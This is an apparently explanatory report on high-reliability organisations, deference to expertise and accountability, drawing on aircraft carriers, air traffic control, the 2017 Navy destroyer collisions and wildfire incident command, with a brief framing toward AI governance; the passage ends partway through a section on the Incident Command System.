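# High-reliability organisations and AI governance: deference to expertise and its limits

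## What high-reliability organisations are and what deference to expertise means

A high-reliability organisation (HRO) is one that runs a hazardous, complex operation for long periods with almost no serious failures. The standard examples are aircraft carriers, air traffic control centres and nuclear power stations. A group at the University of California, Berkeley began studying HROs in the mid-1980s. Hospitals, fire services and people who write about the governance of advanced AI have since drawn on the results.

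When something unexpected happens in an HRO, the power to make decisions tends to move from its formal holder to whoever knows most about the problem, whatever that person's rank, and to return afterwards. This is usually called deference to expertise. It fits poorly with the ordinary way of holding organisations to account, which is to ask the person in charge to explain what happened. If that person did not make the decision, it is not obvious who should explain.

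### The puzzle of the 1980s

In 1984 the American sociologist Charles Perrow published *Normal Accidents*, a book prompted by the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Perrow argued that systems combining interactive complexity with tight coupling are bound to have serious accidents, however well people run them.

Interactive complexity means that the parts of a system can affect each other in ways nobody planned or can easily see. Psych Safety's *Normal Accidents* summarises Perrow's own example, in which someone is trying to get to an interview. The coffee pot cracks, the car keys are behind a locked door, the neighbour's car has a dead generator, and a bus strike removes the last way of getting there. Each failure is trivial and each had a backup. The problem is how they combine, so even great care with the coffee pot would not have helped much.

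Tight coupling means that one step follows another so fast or so rigidly that there is little time or slack to correct an error. Perrow took the term from mechanics, where it means "no slack or buffer or give between two items" (quoted from the book in *when accidents are normal*). Cars travelling nose to tail at motorway speed are tightly coupled because when the first driver brakes, the second has no time to find out why. If the cars were a hundred metres apart, the same braking would only be an inconvenience.

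People can usually live with one of these properties. An assembly line is tightly coupled, but its steps run in an order everybody can see. A university is full of unexpected interactions, but few of them happen fast. Perrow worried about systems with both, such as airliners. Collins's *Charles Perrow's Normal Accidents* retells a case from Perrow's book that began with an on-board coffee maker. The crew put out a fire, which reignited twice during the descent. They could not dump fuel, so they landed 21,000 pounds overweight, at night. Without landing flaps, thrust reversers or a working anti-skid system, the pilots braked hard. The brakes caught fire and then failed, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway. Perrow called this kind of event a normal accident, meaning that the possibility was inherent in the system, not that anyone could have predicted it.

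People now call this view normal accident theory. According to PSNet's *Normal Accidents* (2019), a US health agency's summary of the book, a major accident in such a setting becomes more likely over time, whatever people do to make it safer.

The Berkeley researchers Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, soon joined by the organisational psychologist Karl Weick, had a different observation to explain. They had access to three organisations that worked with complicated and dangerous technology, often at speed, yet hardly ever had a serious accident: the US Navy's Nimitz-class aircraft carriers, the federal air traffic control system, and the Diablo Canyon nuclear power plant in California. Weick and Sutcliffe (2015), in *Managing the Unexpected*, describe the organisations' common problem as "a million accidents waiting to happen that didn't". The project began with a one-day workshop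 aboard the carrier USS Carl Vinson, where managers from all three organisations felt that they faced the same challenges, as Roberts recalls in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*. The researchers then relied on long case studies. Questionnaires and formal interviews were of little use, because designing a good questionnaire requires already knowing the basics.

Researchers have never fully agreed on what qualifies an organisation as an HRO. As a rough test, Roberts proposed asking whether the organisation could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times but did not. Rochlin offered a fuller list of criteria in 1993. An HRO must stay safe to be allowed to operate, but it must also deliver a high level of service, and it cannot easily trade one for the other. It cannot learn its main task by trial and error, because it may not get another try after the first error. It has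 to manage its technology in real time, because nobody can foresee more than the general nature of its failures. If it slips, outsiders notice and criticise it almost immediately.

Roberts openly acknowledges the weaknesses of this research. Researchers mostly pick organisations they already believe to be reliable and then look for what those organisations share, which leaves open whether unreliable ones share it too. The Berkeley group also studied parts of organisations, such as the flight deck rather than the whole navy, and knew little of their history. Roberts illustrates why history matters with an apocryphal story about a US Army gun crew on the eve of the Second World War. One man stood to the side with his arm out and his fist clenched every time the gun fired, and nobody could explain why until a veteran of the previous war pointed out that he was holding the horses, which were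 no longer there. Some habits of reliable organisations may also have outlived their purpose. The Berkeley findings are therefore decent evidence about how some very safe organisations behaved, but much weaker evidence that another organisation would become safe by copying them.

### Five principles, one of which changed its name

In 1999 Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld condensed the field studies into five processes. They were interested in what people in HROs do from moment to moment that stops small errors from growing into large ones. Psych Safety's *Organizing for High Reliability*, a summary of their paper, lists the processes as follows.

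- Preoccupation with failure: people treat any lapse or near miss as a sign that something may be wrong with the whole system, and they reward colleagues who report their own mistakes. One engineer who owned up to a costly error received champagne.
- Reluctance to simplify interpretations: people distrust the first tidy explanation and keep several views of a problem alive. Staff at Diablo Canyon, according to *Organizing for Reliable Work*, remind themselves that they have neither experienced nor deduced all the ways in which the plant could fail.
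- Sensitivity to operations: people at every level try to keep track of what is happening on the front line right now.
- Commitment to resilience: people assume that some errors will get through, so they build up the capacity to contain them and recover, if necessary by improvising.
- Underspecification of structures: the organisation does not tie every kind of problem to a fixed rank, so that a decision can travel to whoever has the relevant knowledge.

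The last of these, "underspecification of structures", became "deference to expertise" within a few years, when Weick and Sutcliffe turned the paper into a book for managers, *Managing the Unexpected* (first edition 2001). The wording was not quite settled at first, as *Organizing for Reliable Work*, which adapts the 2001 edition, has "willingness to organize around expertise".

The older name for deference to expertise, underspecified structure, means something different. It describes an organisation that deliberately leaves gaps in its chart, and when trouble comes an informal group forms around the problem, deals with it and dissolves. Deference to expertise describes how one person treats another, and with the new name a claim about loose structure became advice about whom to obey. *Managing the Unexpected*, a short article Weick and Sutcliffe wrote for business managers around the time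 of Enron's collapse, tells them to shift the leadership role during troubled times to the person or team with the most expertise and experience for the problem at hand.

Unlike a description, advice of this sort has to be put into practice, so somebody must recognise the expert and declare when troubled times begin and end. The article gives no rules for doing this. It tells managers to empower the expert and not to choose who decides by rank alone, and it leaves the rest to judgement.

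The advice also lost some of its conditions. In Roberts's account of the early findings, decisions migrate to experts in emergencies and when work is moving fast, while routine decisions remain hierarchical. Managers continue to monitor the decisions they have handed over and step in if they see that something is about to go wrong. The second edition of *Managing the Unexpected* (2007) is more sweeping. It says that decisions are made on the front line and that authority migrates to the people with the most expertise, regardless of rank. A manager who took only that sentence from the book might wrongly conclude that HROs have little use for hierarchy. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts of the Berkeley group were surprised to find flexibility on the carriers inside a steep military chain of command.

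Two further features of the five principles matter for accountability. In the preface to the 2015 edition, Weick and Sutcliffe distinguish organising from formal design, and write that organising often amounts to "workarounds necessitated by flawed formal designs". If so, the official chart will often be a poor guide to who decided what, and an investigator relying on it may question the wrong person. The principles are also mostly habits of mind, so a company could adopt all five without creating any office with the power to block a decision. The philosopher Daniel Little points out in *High reliability organizations* that Weick and Sutcliffe give little prominence to things other writers stress, including a safety executive who has real power and is independent of production.

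### What counts as expertise

Weick and Sutcliffe distinguish deferring to expertise from obeying the most senior or most experienced person. They note that some people have the same experience over and over and learn little from it. Technical knowledge is not enough either, because recovering from error also requires knowledge of the wider system, one's co-workers and, above all, oneself.

Deference also depends on reputation. *Principle 5*, the chapter on deference in the 2015 edition, opens with a quotation about what snake oil salesmen, radiologists and computer scientists have in common: "a constituency that perceives them to be experts". People can only defer to someone they find credible, but a credible person can be wrong. Roberts suggests that HROs' continuous training helps keep credibility in line with expertise, because it builds trust and credibility among co-workers as well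 as skill. People who have drilled together for months have a much better basis for judging who is good at what than a committee of strangers does.

*Managing the Unexpected*, by Weick and Sutcliffe, uses a forest fire as its worked example. In May 2000 a crew set out to burn 300 acres of a national monument in New Mexico to remove fuel that might feed a worse fire later. The fire, known as Cerro Grande, escaped, burned 48,000 acres and 235 homes, and did $1 billion of damage in and around Los Alamos. Weick and Sutcliffe find that there was too little deference to expertise in this case, and possibly also too much.

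The first problem was a shortage of firefighters. At three in the morning Mike Powell, the "burn boss" in charge on the mountain, asked the regional dispatch centre for twenty fresh firefighters. The dispatcher replied that he could not approve this and would have to ask his supervisor, who came in at seven. The dispatcher knew far less about the fire than Powell did, but he deferred to his supervisor rather than to Powell. The crew did not arrive until eleven.

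By then Paul Gleason had taken over from Powell. Gleason was a legend among wildland firefighters, and everybody deferred to him, although others failed to carry out many of his decisions. Weick and Sutcliffe raise what they call a remote possibility that his colleagues watched the fire less carefully because they assumed a man of his stature would catch anything that mattered. Gleason was well aware of his own limits, but the people around him may not have been. Though a conjecture, this still seems right as a warning, because an expert's judgement depends partly on what other people notice and report, and it gets worse if deferring to the expert makes them stop looking.

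The second of the five principles, reluctance to simplify, works against this danger. Psych Safety describes it as involving being sceptical and double-checking rather than deferring. Anyone who applies only the fifth principle, deference to expertise, loses that check.

### Authority, responsibility and accountability

Authority is the recognised power to make a decision that others will follow. Powell had it on the mountain until ten o'clock on the Friday morning, when Gleason took over as burn boss. Deference to expertise is a way of moving authority between people, sometimes with a formal handover like this one but often without one.

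In *Designing Responsibility*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (2017) gives two criteria for moral responsibility. A person is responsible for an outcome if their acts or omissions helped to cause it, and if they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. Thompson does not excuse negligent ignorance, so an executive who should have known that a certain kind of mistake was probable cannot plead ignorance of the particular one a subordinate made. Nor does he accept "someone else would have done it", because if that excused one person it would excuse everyone else involved, and nobody would be responsible. On these criteria, a chief who hands a decision to an expert keeps some of the responsibility, and can be at fault for choosing the wrong expert or failing to keep watch.

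Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor is obliged to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A minister answers to parliament in this way, and a doctor to a disciplinary tribunal. The consequences can be informal, and the forum need not impose them every time, but if the actor could never face any, they are only supplying information.

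This narrow definition excludes much of what organisations call accountability. Transparency is not enough, because a company can publish everything it does without any particular body having the job of scrutinising it. Consulting the public beforehand does not count either, because accountability concerns past conduct. Control is broader than accountability, since a manager can monitor a subordinate and step in without the subordinate having to justify anything to anyone. The swift public criticism in Rochlin's definition of an HRO counts as accountability only if somebody has to respond to it.

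So a person can be responsible for a decision without being accountable for it, if nobody ever asks them to explain it. A minister who resigns over an official's mistake is accountable without having decided anything.

Responsibility is harder to assign when many people each contributed a little. Thompson's *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* named this the problem of many hands in 1980. In the Cerro Grande fire, several comparatively small errors contributed to the loss of 235 homes. Powell underestimated the burn's complexity because somebody had posted the wrong rating scale on the internet and nobody at five federal agencies had noticed. He used that scale correctly, but the right one would have rated the burn moderately to highly complex, and he was not qualified to run a highly complex burn. Dispatchers and park staff also read the rule on standby crews differently, and they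 argued about who would pay while the fire grew.

Bovens describes four ways a forum can respond. It can hold the organisation as a whole to account, so it doesn't have to sort out who was individually responsible. It can go to the top official, who answers for everyone. It can pick any member and hold them answerable for the whole, which is quick and usually unjust. Or it can judge each person by what they actually did, which Bovens regards as the most morally adequate.

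Deference to expertise complicates the two most natural choices of whom to hold accountable. If the forum chooses the person at the top, it is judging someone who did not make the decision and who, by the standards of HRO theory, was right not to make it. If it judges individuals by their contributions, it may reach the expert, who perhaps had ten minutes to decide, no formal mandate and a superior's implied consent. Each can blame the other with some justification. Holding the organisation accountable avoids this, but Thompson objects that it leaves every member equally blamed or equally excused, and that individuals bear the penalties anyway.

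Thompson's remedy is to appoint particular people in advance to oversee an organisation's structure and correct its defects, or at least recommend corrections, so that after a failure everyone knows who should have done so. These overseers need to be independent of the people they oversee and to know the organisation well. These requirements conflict, since most inside knowledge comes from years of working there and from friends who still do. "Knowing more may require depending more," Thompson writes. Overseers who lack that knowledge will have to defer to the people they are supposed to question.

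To judge whether an organisation has deferred to expertise without losing accountability, an observer needs to ask:

1. Who knew most about the problem at the time, and could the others tell?
2. Who actually decided, whoever held the formal power to do so?
3. By what rule did the decision move to that person, and what brought it back?
4. Who answered for the result, to which forum, and with what possible consequences?

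## Aircraft carriers and air traffic control

Most of the evidence that decisions in HROs move to the people with expertise comes from fieldwork on aircraft carriers and in air traffic control in the 1980s. The Berkeley researchers followed two nuclear-powered carriers, USS Carl Vinson and USS Enterprise, under four captains in total, from training off California to the South China Sea. Roberts also watched the first sea trials of USS Theodore Roosevelt. The researchers studied air traffic control at the control centres of the Federal Aviation Administration, which runs the US system.

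Rochlin and colleagues mostly watched people work and asked them about it, though they occasionally joined in. They admit that one of them tried parking aircraft on the model that the crew uses to plan the flight deck, and jammed it so badly that a real crew would have had to push an aeroplane over the side. Reading beforehand would not have helped much, because crews learned most of this work at sea and wrote down very little of it. The manuals covered individual tasks in detail but not how to fit them together.

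### What the researchers counted

An aircraft landing on a carrier catches a steel cable with a hook on its tail, and machinery below the deck called the arresting gear brings it to a stop. The gear has four engines in different compartments, and a separate team sets each one by hand to suit the aircraft's weight and speed. If a team sets its engine for too heavy an aircraft, the cable can pull the hook out, and if the setting is too light, the aircraft can roll slowly off the end of the deck into the sea.

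In April 1987 Enterprise took its 250,000th arrested landing, which makes about a million settings at four per landing. The ship had no record of losing an aircraft because of a wrong setting. Rochlin and colleagues estimated that across the fleet about one setting in a million was wrong, went uncorrected and had serious consequences. They relied on the memory of experienced deck specialists, who thought there had been six or seven such errors in twenty years. Together these figures imply about 80,000 landings a year, which is plausible for a fleet of about a dozen carriers. But the Navy kept no record of wrong settings that were corrected in time, so the estimate doesn't show how often crews made mistakes.

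Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini published the other well-known figures in 1991, in *Working in Practice But Not in Theory*. They reported over 16,000 arrested landings in a six-month deployment, or about ninety a day, and found that aircraft touched each other only about once in 7,000 moves on a crowded deck. Rochlin and colleagues give eight to ten thousand landings for a typical deployment, so the one with 16,000 was probably unusually busy.

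Part of the explanation is that as many as a dozen people in different parts of the ship may be listening to the radio circuit on which the teams report their settings, and two separate stations repeat the numbers. This sounded like chatter to the researchers at first, but they came to think that experienced crew members hardly listen to the words and react almost at once to anything that does not fit the usual pattern.

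### Three modes of authority

La Porte and Consolini found that the same people obeyed different kinds of authority at different times of day. They described routine, high-tempo and emergency modes.

In the routine mode, the organisation works as a formal hierarchy. People follow standard procedures, superiors give orders and subordinates report back to them. On a carrier, subordinates also salute and say "yes, sir".

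The high-tempo mode takes over when work speeds up, as it does on a carrier whenever aircraft are flying. People then defer less to rank and more to skill. Chief petty officers, the senior enlisted specialists, advise commanders, steer lieutenants and intimidate the newest officers. The Navy's frequent rotation of personnel supports this deference to skill. About half the officers on a carrier leave each year, and their replacements have to learn the details of the job from the chiefs. Almost everybody on board is teaching somebody and learning from somebody else, so people have a fair idea of who knows what.

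The change is clearer in air traffic control. Controllers divide the sky into sectors. In a quiet hour, one controller, usually with an assistant, handles the aircraft in a sector and follows standard procedure, keeping them apart by fixed distances that leave a wide margin for error. The supervisor assigns people to screens and is clearly in charge.

When the traffic builds to 22 to 25 aircraft for one controller, colleagues with a moment to spare gather round, without anyone announcing a change of mode. They watch the same screen, look for aircraft that are getting too close, point out anything the controller may have missed, and suggest what to do. The supervisor may join them, but helps rather than giving orders. The controller keeps talking to the pilots, who need to hear from one person. When the traffic thins out, the colleagues leave and the supervisor is in charge again.

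In this example the controller at the screen keeps making the decisions. The supervisor gives up the right to direct, and the controller gets help that no organisation chart provides for. Weick and Sutcliffe's advice to managers leaves open who declares that troubled times have begun and ended. Here nobody needs to, because everyone in the room can see how many aircraft are on the screen.

The emergency mode covers dangers that the organisation has foreseen, such as a fire on the flight deck. People follow a script that they have rehearsed many times, with a duty already assigned to each person, rather than looking for whoever knows most. Carrier crews even practised for losing the people in command, and the researchers watched one drill in which the bridge took simulated casualties.

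According to La Porte and Consolini, expertise displaces rank when work is fast and demanding but still recognisably normal. In a foreseen emergency, sailors follow a script that experts wrote earlier, and stopping to ask who is best qualified to fight a fire would waste time. Popular accounts often contradict this by merging the two modes and saying that the expert takes charge in an emergency. Roberts's own summary encourages that reading because it puts emergencies alongside fast-moving work. The three modes offer much less guidance about emergencies that nobody has foreseen.

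Perrow held that complexity calls for local decisions and tight coupling calls for central control, so no organisation can satisfy both demands. Berkeley researchers replied that an organisation can switch between central and local control within a short time.

### The deckhand who can stop everything

Even the lowest-ranking sailor on the flight deck can suspend flight operations at once, without asking a superior. Rochlin and colleagues stress that sailors are obliged, not just allowed, to call a halt when they see a danger that requires one. Events on the deck can move too fast for an appeal up the chain of command.

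Superiors may review the decision later and may criticise it, but they will not penalise the sailor for being wrong. If he was right, they will often congratulate him in public.

This stop authority is a narrow form of deference to expertise. The sailor only has to have seen something that the officers in the tower have not, such as a loose object or a man in the wrong place. He need not know more about flying than they do. He can stop flight operations but not direct them. An unnecessary halt wastes time and perhaps fuel, while failing to halt when necessary can kill people, so it makes sense to let many people call a halt and only a few decide what happens next.

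A sailor who raises a false alarm faces no penalty, but he is still accountable on Bovens's definition. He has to explain himself to superiors who can judge and criticise him, and informal consequences of that kind are enough. Because stopping is a duty, he can also be at fault for keeping quiet. The rule therefore removes the fear of punishment for false alarms but not for silence, which is the more dangerous error.

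### Why decisions move

In *Decision Dynamics in Two High Reliability Military Organizations*, Roberts, Stout and Halpern (1994) used evidence from two nuclear carriers to try to explain why decisions migrate in general. They found that ways of deciding changed often and that men at the lowest levels could make important decisions. They attributed the changes to two groups of factors. The first concerns the task, including how technically complex it is, how much each job depends on the others, and whether a rare event could be catastrophic. The second is psychological and includes accountability and salience, meaning how much a problem stands out.

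Accountability in this model helps determine who makes a decision, as well as what happens after an accident. It could plausibly discourage deference to expertise or encourage it. An officer who expects to take the blame may keep a decision that a petty officer would make better, or the petty officer may pass it up so that someone else carries the risk. But an officer who will have to answer for the result also has a strong reason to give the decision to the best-informed person available. Observations from two ships cannot settle which effect is stronger.

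### What kept people accountable

The carriers kept their hierarchy alongside this flexibility. Rochlin and colleagues call rank "the lubricant" of the informal processes. Everyone's place in the order was stable and known, so a chief could correct a young officer without either wondering what it meant for their standing. Officers of the same rank competed for promotion, but each did better if the whole unit did well, and the researchers rarely saw anyone hoard information. People from many units planned the next day's flying by arguing it out in person and by telephone, and a superior gave a direct order only in the rare case of deadlock.

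Military law and the usual system of reports and promotion boards also applied in every mode. A lieutenant who took a chief's advice at a busy moment still outranked the chief and still had to account for what he did.

The captain was at the top of the carrier's hierarchy. Under Article 0802 of Navy Regulations, part of the U.S. Navy's *The Commanding Officer*, commanding officers have absolute responsibility for their command unless a competent authority relieves them of it. They may delegate authority to subordinates to carry out details, but under the same rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), delegation "shall in no way relieve" them of their continued responsibility for the safety of the whole command.

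The Navy separates authority from responsibility, which usually go together. Authority can pass down to a chief or a deckhand and back several times in an afternoon, while responsibility stays with the captain. This solves the accountability problem that deference to expertise creates, because an investigator always knows where to start, but it puts a heavy burden on one person. A captain on one of the ships in the Berkeley study told the researchers that he had the best job in the world, but that a hundred things beyond his control could go wrong and wreck his career.

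### Two collisions in 2017

Two destroyers of the US Seventh Fleet collided with merchant ships in the summer of 2017, and seventeen sailors died. The National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal agency, reconstructed the first accident in *Collision between US Navy Destroyer Fitzgerald and Philippine-Flag Container Ship ACX Crystal* (2020).

On the night of 16 June USS Fitzgerald was heading south from its base in Japan, across busy shipping routes. At about eleven the captain went to bed, leaving the bridge to the officer of the deck, who is responsible for navigating the ship safely during a watch. His standing orders required her to call him if another ship was going to pass within three miles. That night he also doubled the distance she could stray from the planned route before calling him, so that he could "get a little more sleep before the next day".

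She called him at 12:33. Several more ships then came within three miles, and she did not call again. Some time after 1:20 her assistant looked at the container ship ACX Crystal through large binoculars and told her to slow down. She replied that this would make things worse. At 1:24 the destroyer turned slightly to the right, for reasons that nobody explained to the investigators. If it had held its course, it would have passed half a mile ahead of the other ship. About a minute before the collision the officer of the deck ordered a hard right turn, cancelled it, and ordered hard left at top speed. A boatswain's mate with nine years' more service than the sailor at the helm grabbed the wheel and turned it himself. This was about the only time in the episode when a decision visibly passed to someone more experienced, and it happened too late to prevent the collision.

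Others on board knew things that might have helped. The second-in-command told investigators that he did not trust the officer of the deck. He had been comfortable leaving her in charge because an experienced man, in the Navy since 1994, could back her up from the combat information centre, where crew track nearby ships and aircraft. That man described his involvement with the bridge as "somewhat limited". The second-in-command had never mentioned his doubts to the captain, partly because he trusted the captain's judgement of her more than his own. The captain, who had taken command only the month before, told investigators that he had a lot of young officers whose performance he had not personally observed.

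This was deference to the captain's position and reputation, not to better knowledge. The officer of the deck had charge of the ship because it was her turn, not because she knew most. The rule for bringing the decision back to the captain was clear enough, but it relied on her noticing that she needed help and asking for it. Aboard the carriers, relatively junior officers in the equivalent room also nominally made crucial decisions, but Rochlin and colleagues saw considerable senior oversight even in calm periods, with several people "just watching". On the Fitzgerald, by contrast, the two senior officers were both in bed or on their way there by half past eleven.

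The second accident happened on 21 August, as USS John S. McCain entered the crowded Singapore Strait. According to the Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision*, the captain noticed at 5:19 a.m. that the helmsman was struggling to manage the steering and the engines at once. He ordered the crew to give control of the engines to a second sailor at the next console, but somebody accidentally transferred the steering as well. The helmsman wrongly thought the ship had lost its steering. In the confusion, the destroyer swung into the path of a tanker, and ten sailors died in the collision.

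The Navy's findings, published in USNI News' *USS Fitzgerald, USS John S. McCain Collision Report* (2017), fault the McCain's captain for disregarding the advice of his second-in-command, his navigator and his senior watch officer. All three had wanted him to post the special team that handles the ship in confined waters earlier. This was a plain failure to defer to expertise. Once the steering seemed to fail, however, there was no expertise on the bridge to defer to, because nobody there, including the captain, had been properly trained to work the console in a steering failure.

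Neither collision is a clean test of the carrier research, because both ships were destroyers and both accidents involved navigation rather than flying. In 1987 Rochlin and colleagues had already noted that the navigation bridge runs on more formal and traditional rules than the flight deck, and that Roberts thought rules like the deckhand's would help there too. One of the two carriers they studied, Enterprise, had recently run aground off San Diego, so a ship can evidently be highly reliable in one part of its work and much less so in another.

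### Who answered for the collisions

The Navy did not leave it at the two captains:

- Commander Bryce Benson of the Fitzgerald accepted full responsibility. ProPublica's *Blame Over Justice* recounts how the Navy fired and reprimanded him, and then decided to charge him with negligent homicide as well. In April 2019 it dropped the case for what it called legal reasons. He received instead a letter of censure from the Secretary of the Navy, which, according to Navy Times' *In the aftermath of the Fitzgerald collision* (2019), blamed his "ineffective leadership and poor judgement".
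- The Fitzgerald's officer of the deck pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty. The U.S. Navy lists her sentence as a reprimand and the loss of two-thirds of her pay for three months.
- The officer in charge of the Fitzgerald's combat information centre had her case dropped at the same time as Benson's and received a similar letter. Such letters carry no legal weight and serve to shame people publicly, as KPBS (2019) explained.
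- Commander Alfredo Sanchez of the John S. McCain pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty. He received a reprimand, lost some pay and agreed to retire. "I am ultimately responsible and stand accountable," he told the court, in the account of Stars and Stripes' *Former USS John S. McCain commander pleads guilty*.
- A chief petty officer on the same ship admitted that he had inadequately trained the sailors on the bridge, as USNI News' *Senior Enlisted USS McCain Sailor Pleads Guilty to Dereliction Charge in Collision* (2018) reported.

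*McCain second-in-command found guilty of dereliction charge* (Navy Times, 2018) reports that eighteen sailors from the two ships also received non-judicial punishment, which a superior imposes without a trial. CBS News reported that the Navy fired the vice admiral who commanded the Seventh Fleet.

The Navy therefore combined two of the four responses that Bovens describes. It held the person at the top of each ship responsible, and it judged individuals by what they had done. Under the rule of absolute responsibility, no captain could escape blame by pointing out that he had been asleep or that somebody else had pressed the button. The investigators also held subordinates answerable for their own conduct, so the captain's responsibility did not replace theirs.

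It worked less well above the level of the ship. The lawyer for the officer in the combat information centre argued, as KPBS reported, that other people had set the pace of work that left the ship short of staff and training. A defence lawyer has an interest in arguing this, but the independent investigators gave it some support. In *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019), the NTSB named the Navy's lack of effective oversight as the probable cause of the John S. McCain collision. For the Fitzgerald collision, it placed primary responsibility on the bridge team and listed the Navy's oversight of scheduling, training and fatigue as a contributing factor. The officer of the deck had been up since four the previous morning, apart from an hour's nap, and the Navy had no programme to manage fatigue.

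The NTSB, however, does not assign blame. It can pass judgement on a fleet and make recommendations, but it cannot impose consequences on the people who run it. Fleet commanders, the Navy's leadership and Congress all helped to create the conditions on the two ships. Senator John McCain blamed Congress for the state of the budget.

Some naval officers think it is dangerous even to ask whether causes outside the ship contributed. Bryan McGrath, a retired destroyer captain, argued that either the commanding officer is to blame or "Big Navy" is, and that looking beyond the ship dilutes the responsibility of command. An article in War on the Rocks compares his argument with a 1952 *Wall Street Journal* editorial on "the cruel business of accountability", written after a destroyer collided with a carrier and 176 men died. McGrath has a point about incentives, because a captain who can blame the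 system may take less care. But holding an admiral fully answerable for sending a tired and poorly trained crew to sea does not make the captain any less answerable for going to bed in a shipping lane.

The rule of command responsibility is as strict as ever. On 12 February 2025 the carrier USS Harry S. Truman collided with a merchant ship near Port Said. Eight days later the Navy removed the captain, citing a loss of confidence (U.S. Navy, *Commanding Officer of USS Harry S. Truman Relieved*, 2025).

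### The conditions behind the record

The Berkeley researchers thought that several conditions had made such results possible: a technology that people understood well, goals that everyone agreed on, ample resources, and close scrutiny from outsiders. They never claimed that just any organisation could achieve the same results. These conditions matter to anyone who wants to apply the findings to other organisations, such as hospitals or AI developers.

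Deference to expertise is possible only when someone understands the technology well. The Navy had been landing aircraft on ships since the 1920s, and Rochlin and colleagues describe its written procedures as a "book of historical errors", because each rule reflected something that had once gone wrong. On the John S. McCain, nobody on the bridge understood the steering console well enough to be the expert, and rearranging authority could not have changed that in the few minutes available.

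When people share goals, they can hand over a decision without worrying what the other person will use it for. On the carriers, everyone wanted the aircraft to return safely. The agreement was never perfect, because safety competed with combat readiness and officers resisted demands from other units that might endanger their own. But they all accepted the job itself and argued about how to do it.

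Resources are probably the condition most at risk in practice. The people listening to the radio circuit and "just watching" cost money, as does training, and both look like waste until something goes wrong. Rochlin and colleagues followed one carrier whose preparation the Navy had cut by only two weeks to save money, and the risks to crew and equipment were visibly higher. They also warned that the Navy was a "can-do" organisation, reluctant to admit until very late that it was not ready. The warning still held in 2017, when the Fitzgerald, which had spent most of the previous year in a shipyard, sailed with fewer qualified people than the Navy's own targets required and on a schedule that left its crew hardly any rest.

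In May 2025 an arresting cable failed on the USS Harry S. Truman and a fighter went over the side, though nobody was seriously hurt. The crew had not properly installed a washer, according to the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’*. U.S. Fleet Forces Command listed low manning, limited knowledge, insufficient training and the strain of a long combat deployment among the causes. The researchers' figure of one in a million came from the same kind of machinery, but it concerned wrong settings, which a dozen people on a radio circuit can catch. They cannot catch an improperly installed washer that way. Somebody has to inspect the gear, and the ship needs enough trained people with enough time to do it.

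Many outsiders watch air traffic control. Pilots, airlines and passengers all notice when it fails, and most complain. Far fewer outsiders watch a warship at sea. The Navy itself was supposed to check that the Fitzgerald's procedures and its system for qualifying watch officers were effective, and the NTSB concluded from the events of that night that this process needed review. The NTSB's investigators, who were independent of the Navy, arrived only after the collision.

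## Wildfire command and trauma teams

Carrier crews have months at sea to learn who is good at what, but the people who fight a large forest fire or resuscitate a car-crash victim may have met that day. Because they have to start at once, with no time to work out who should decide, their organisations settle much of this beforehand. Fire services do this mainly with written rules. Trauma teams, which treat badly injured patients as they arrive at hospital, rely on routine and surgical tradition.

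### The Incident Command System

Fire services in the United States use the Incident Command System (ICS) to organise their response to large emergencies. It grew out of a series of disastrous Californian wildfires that began with the Laguna fire in 1970. According to the encyclopedia article *Incident Command System*, studies of the response found that bad communication and management often mattered more than shortages or poor tactics. Accountability was often lacking because the chain of command was unclear.

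Under the Incident Command System (ICS), one incident commander runs the response. Four section chiefs report to the commander, one each for operations (the firefighting itself), planning, logistics and finance. Separate officers handle safety, public information and relations with other agencies. *Distributed Decision Making in Wildland Firefighting* (Taynor, Klein and Thordsen, 1990) describes the system at work on a group of large forest fires. Once about five to seven managers report to one person, the section splits into branches to keep each manager's span of control small. The system also records each person's training and the jobs it qualifies them for, so a commander can give a stranger an important job with some confidence.

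The transfer of command is formal. FEMA, the federal emergency management agency, requires a briefing that gives the new commander all the information essential for continuing safely. It lists four reasons for a transfer, of which only the first concerns expertise: a more qualified person takes over, a change in the incident creates a legal requirement for a different commander, a shift ends, or the response is over and responsibility returns to the home agency.

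The San Diego Fire-Rescue Department's *Command Procedures* assign command by type of vehicle. A truck or specialist unit captain who arrives first takes command, then passes it to the captain of the first engine company to arrive. The rule is crude, but everybody at the scene can apply it in seconds.

On the carriers, people switched to the high-tempo mode without announcing it, which is riskier among strangers. FireRescue1, a trade website, warns of the "command thief", who takes over without a clear transfer. Some take over abruptly, while others correct the commander on the radio or give crews orders from outside the command structure. The crews then have two commanders, and each can blame the other after an accident.

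### How the structure adapts

ICS has many rules and a strict hierarchy, but Gregory Bigley and Karlene Roberts, a member of the original Berkeley group, found in a field study published in 2001 that a large fire department could reshape its organisation very quickly. Naikar and Elix (2016), in *Integrated System Design*, summarise the four mechanisms that Bigley and Roberts identified. The forest fires that Taynor and colleagues observed in the 1980s provide examples of several of these mechanisms.

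The organisation starts with one person and grows, which Bigley and Roberts call structure elaborating. The first captain at the scene becomes incident commander, assesses the situation, makes a plan and assigns jobs as more people arrive. The commander fills only the positions the incident needs, and people cover several functions at once until those positions are filled. On the forest fires, an area command team coordinated the teams fighting each fire. One of its members predicted that a fire would outgrow the team assigned to it. He watched it for a day, and when it grew as he expected, he ordered in one of the national teams that handle the largest fires. Bigley and Roberts also warned, as FireRescue1 reports, that leaders who expand the organisation too early can fill so many positions that too few people are left to do the work.

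People also change jobs during an incident, which is called role switching. The commander opens positions when the situation calls for them, closes them afterwards, and moves or releases the people who held them. When the national team took over the largest fire, the area commander sent the team it had replaced to a worsening fire nearby. This was cheaper than flying them home and staffed the second fire sooner. He also considered their feelings, because a team that has to give up its fire is often disappointed and takes the resentment back to its regular jobs.

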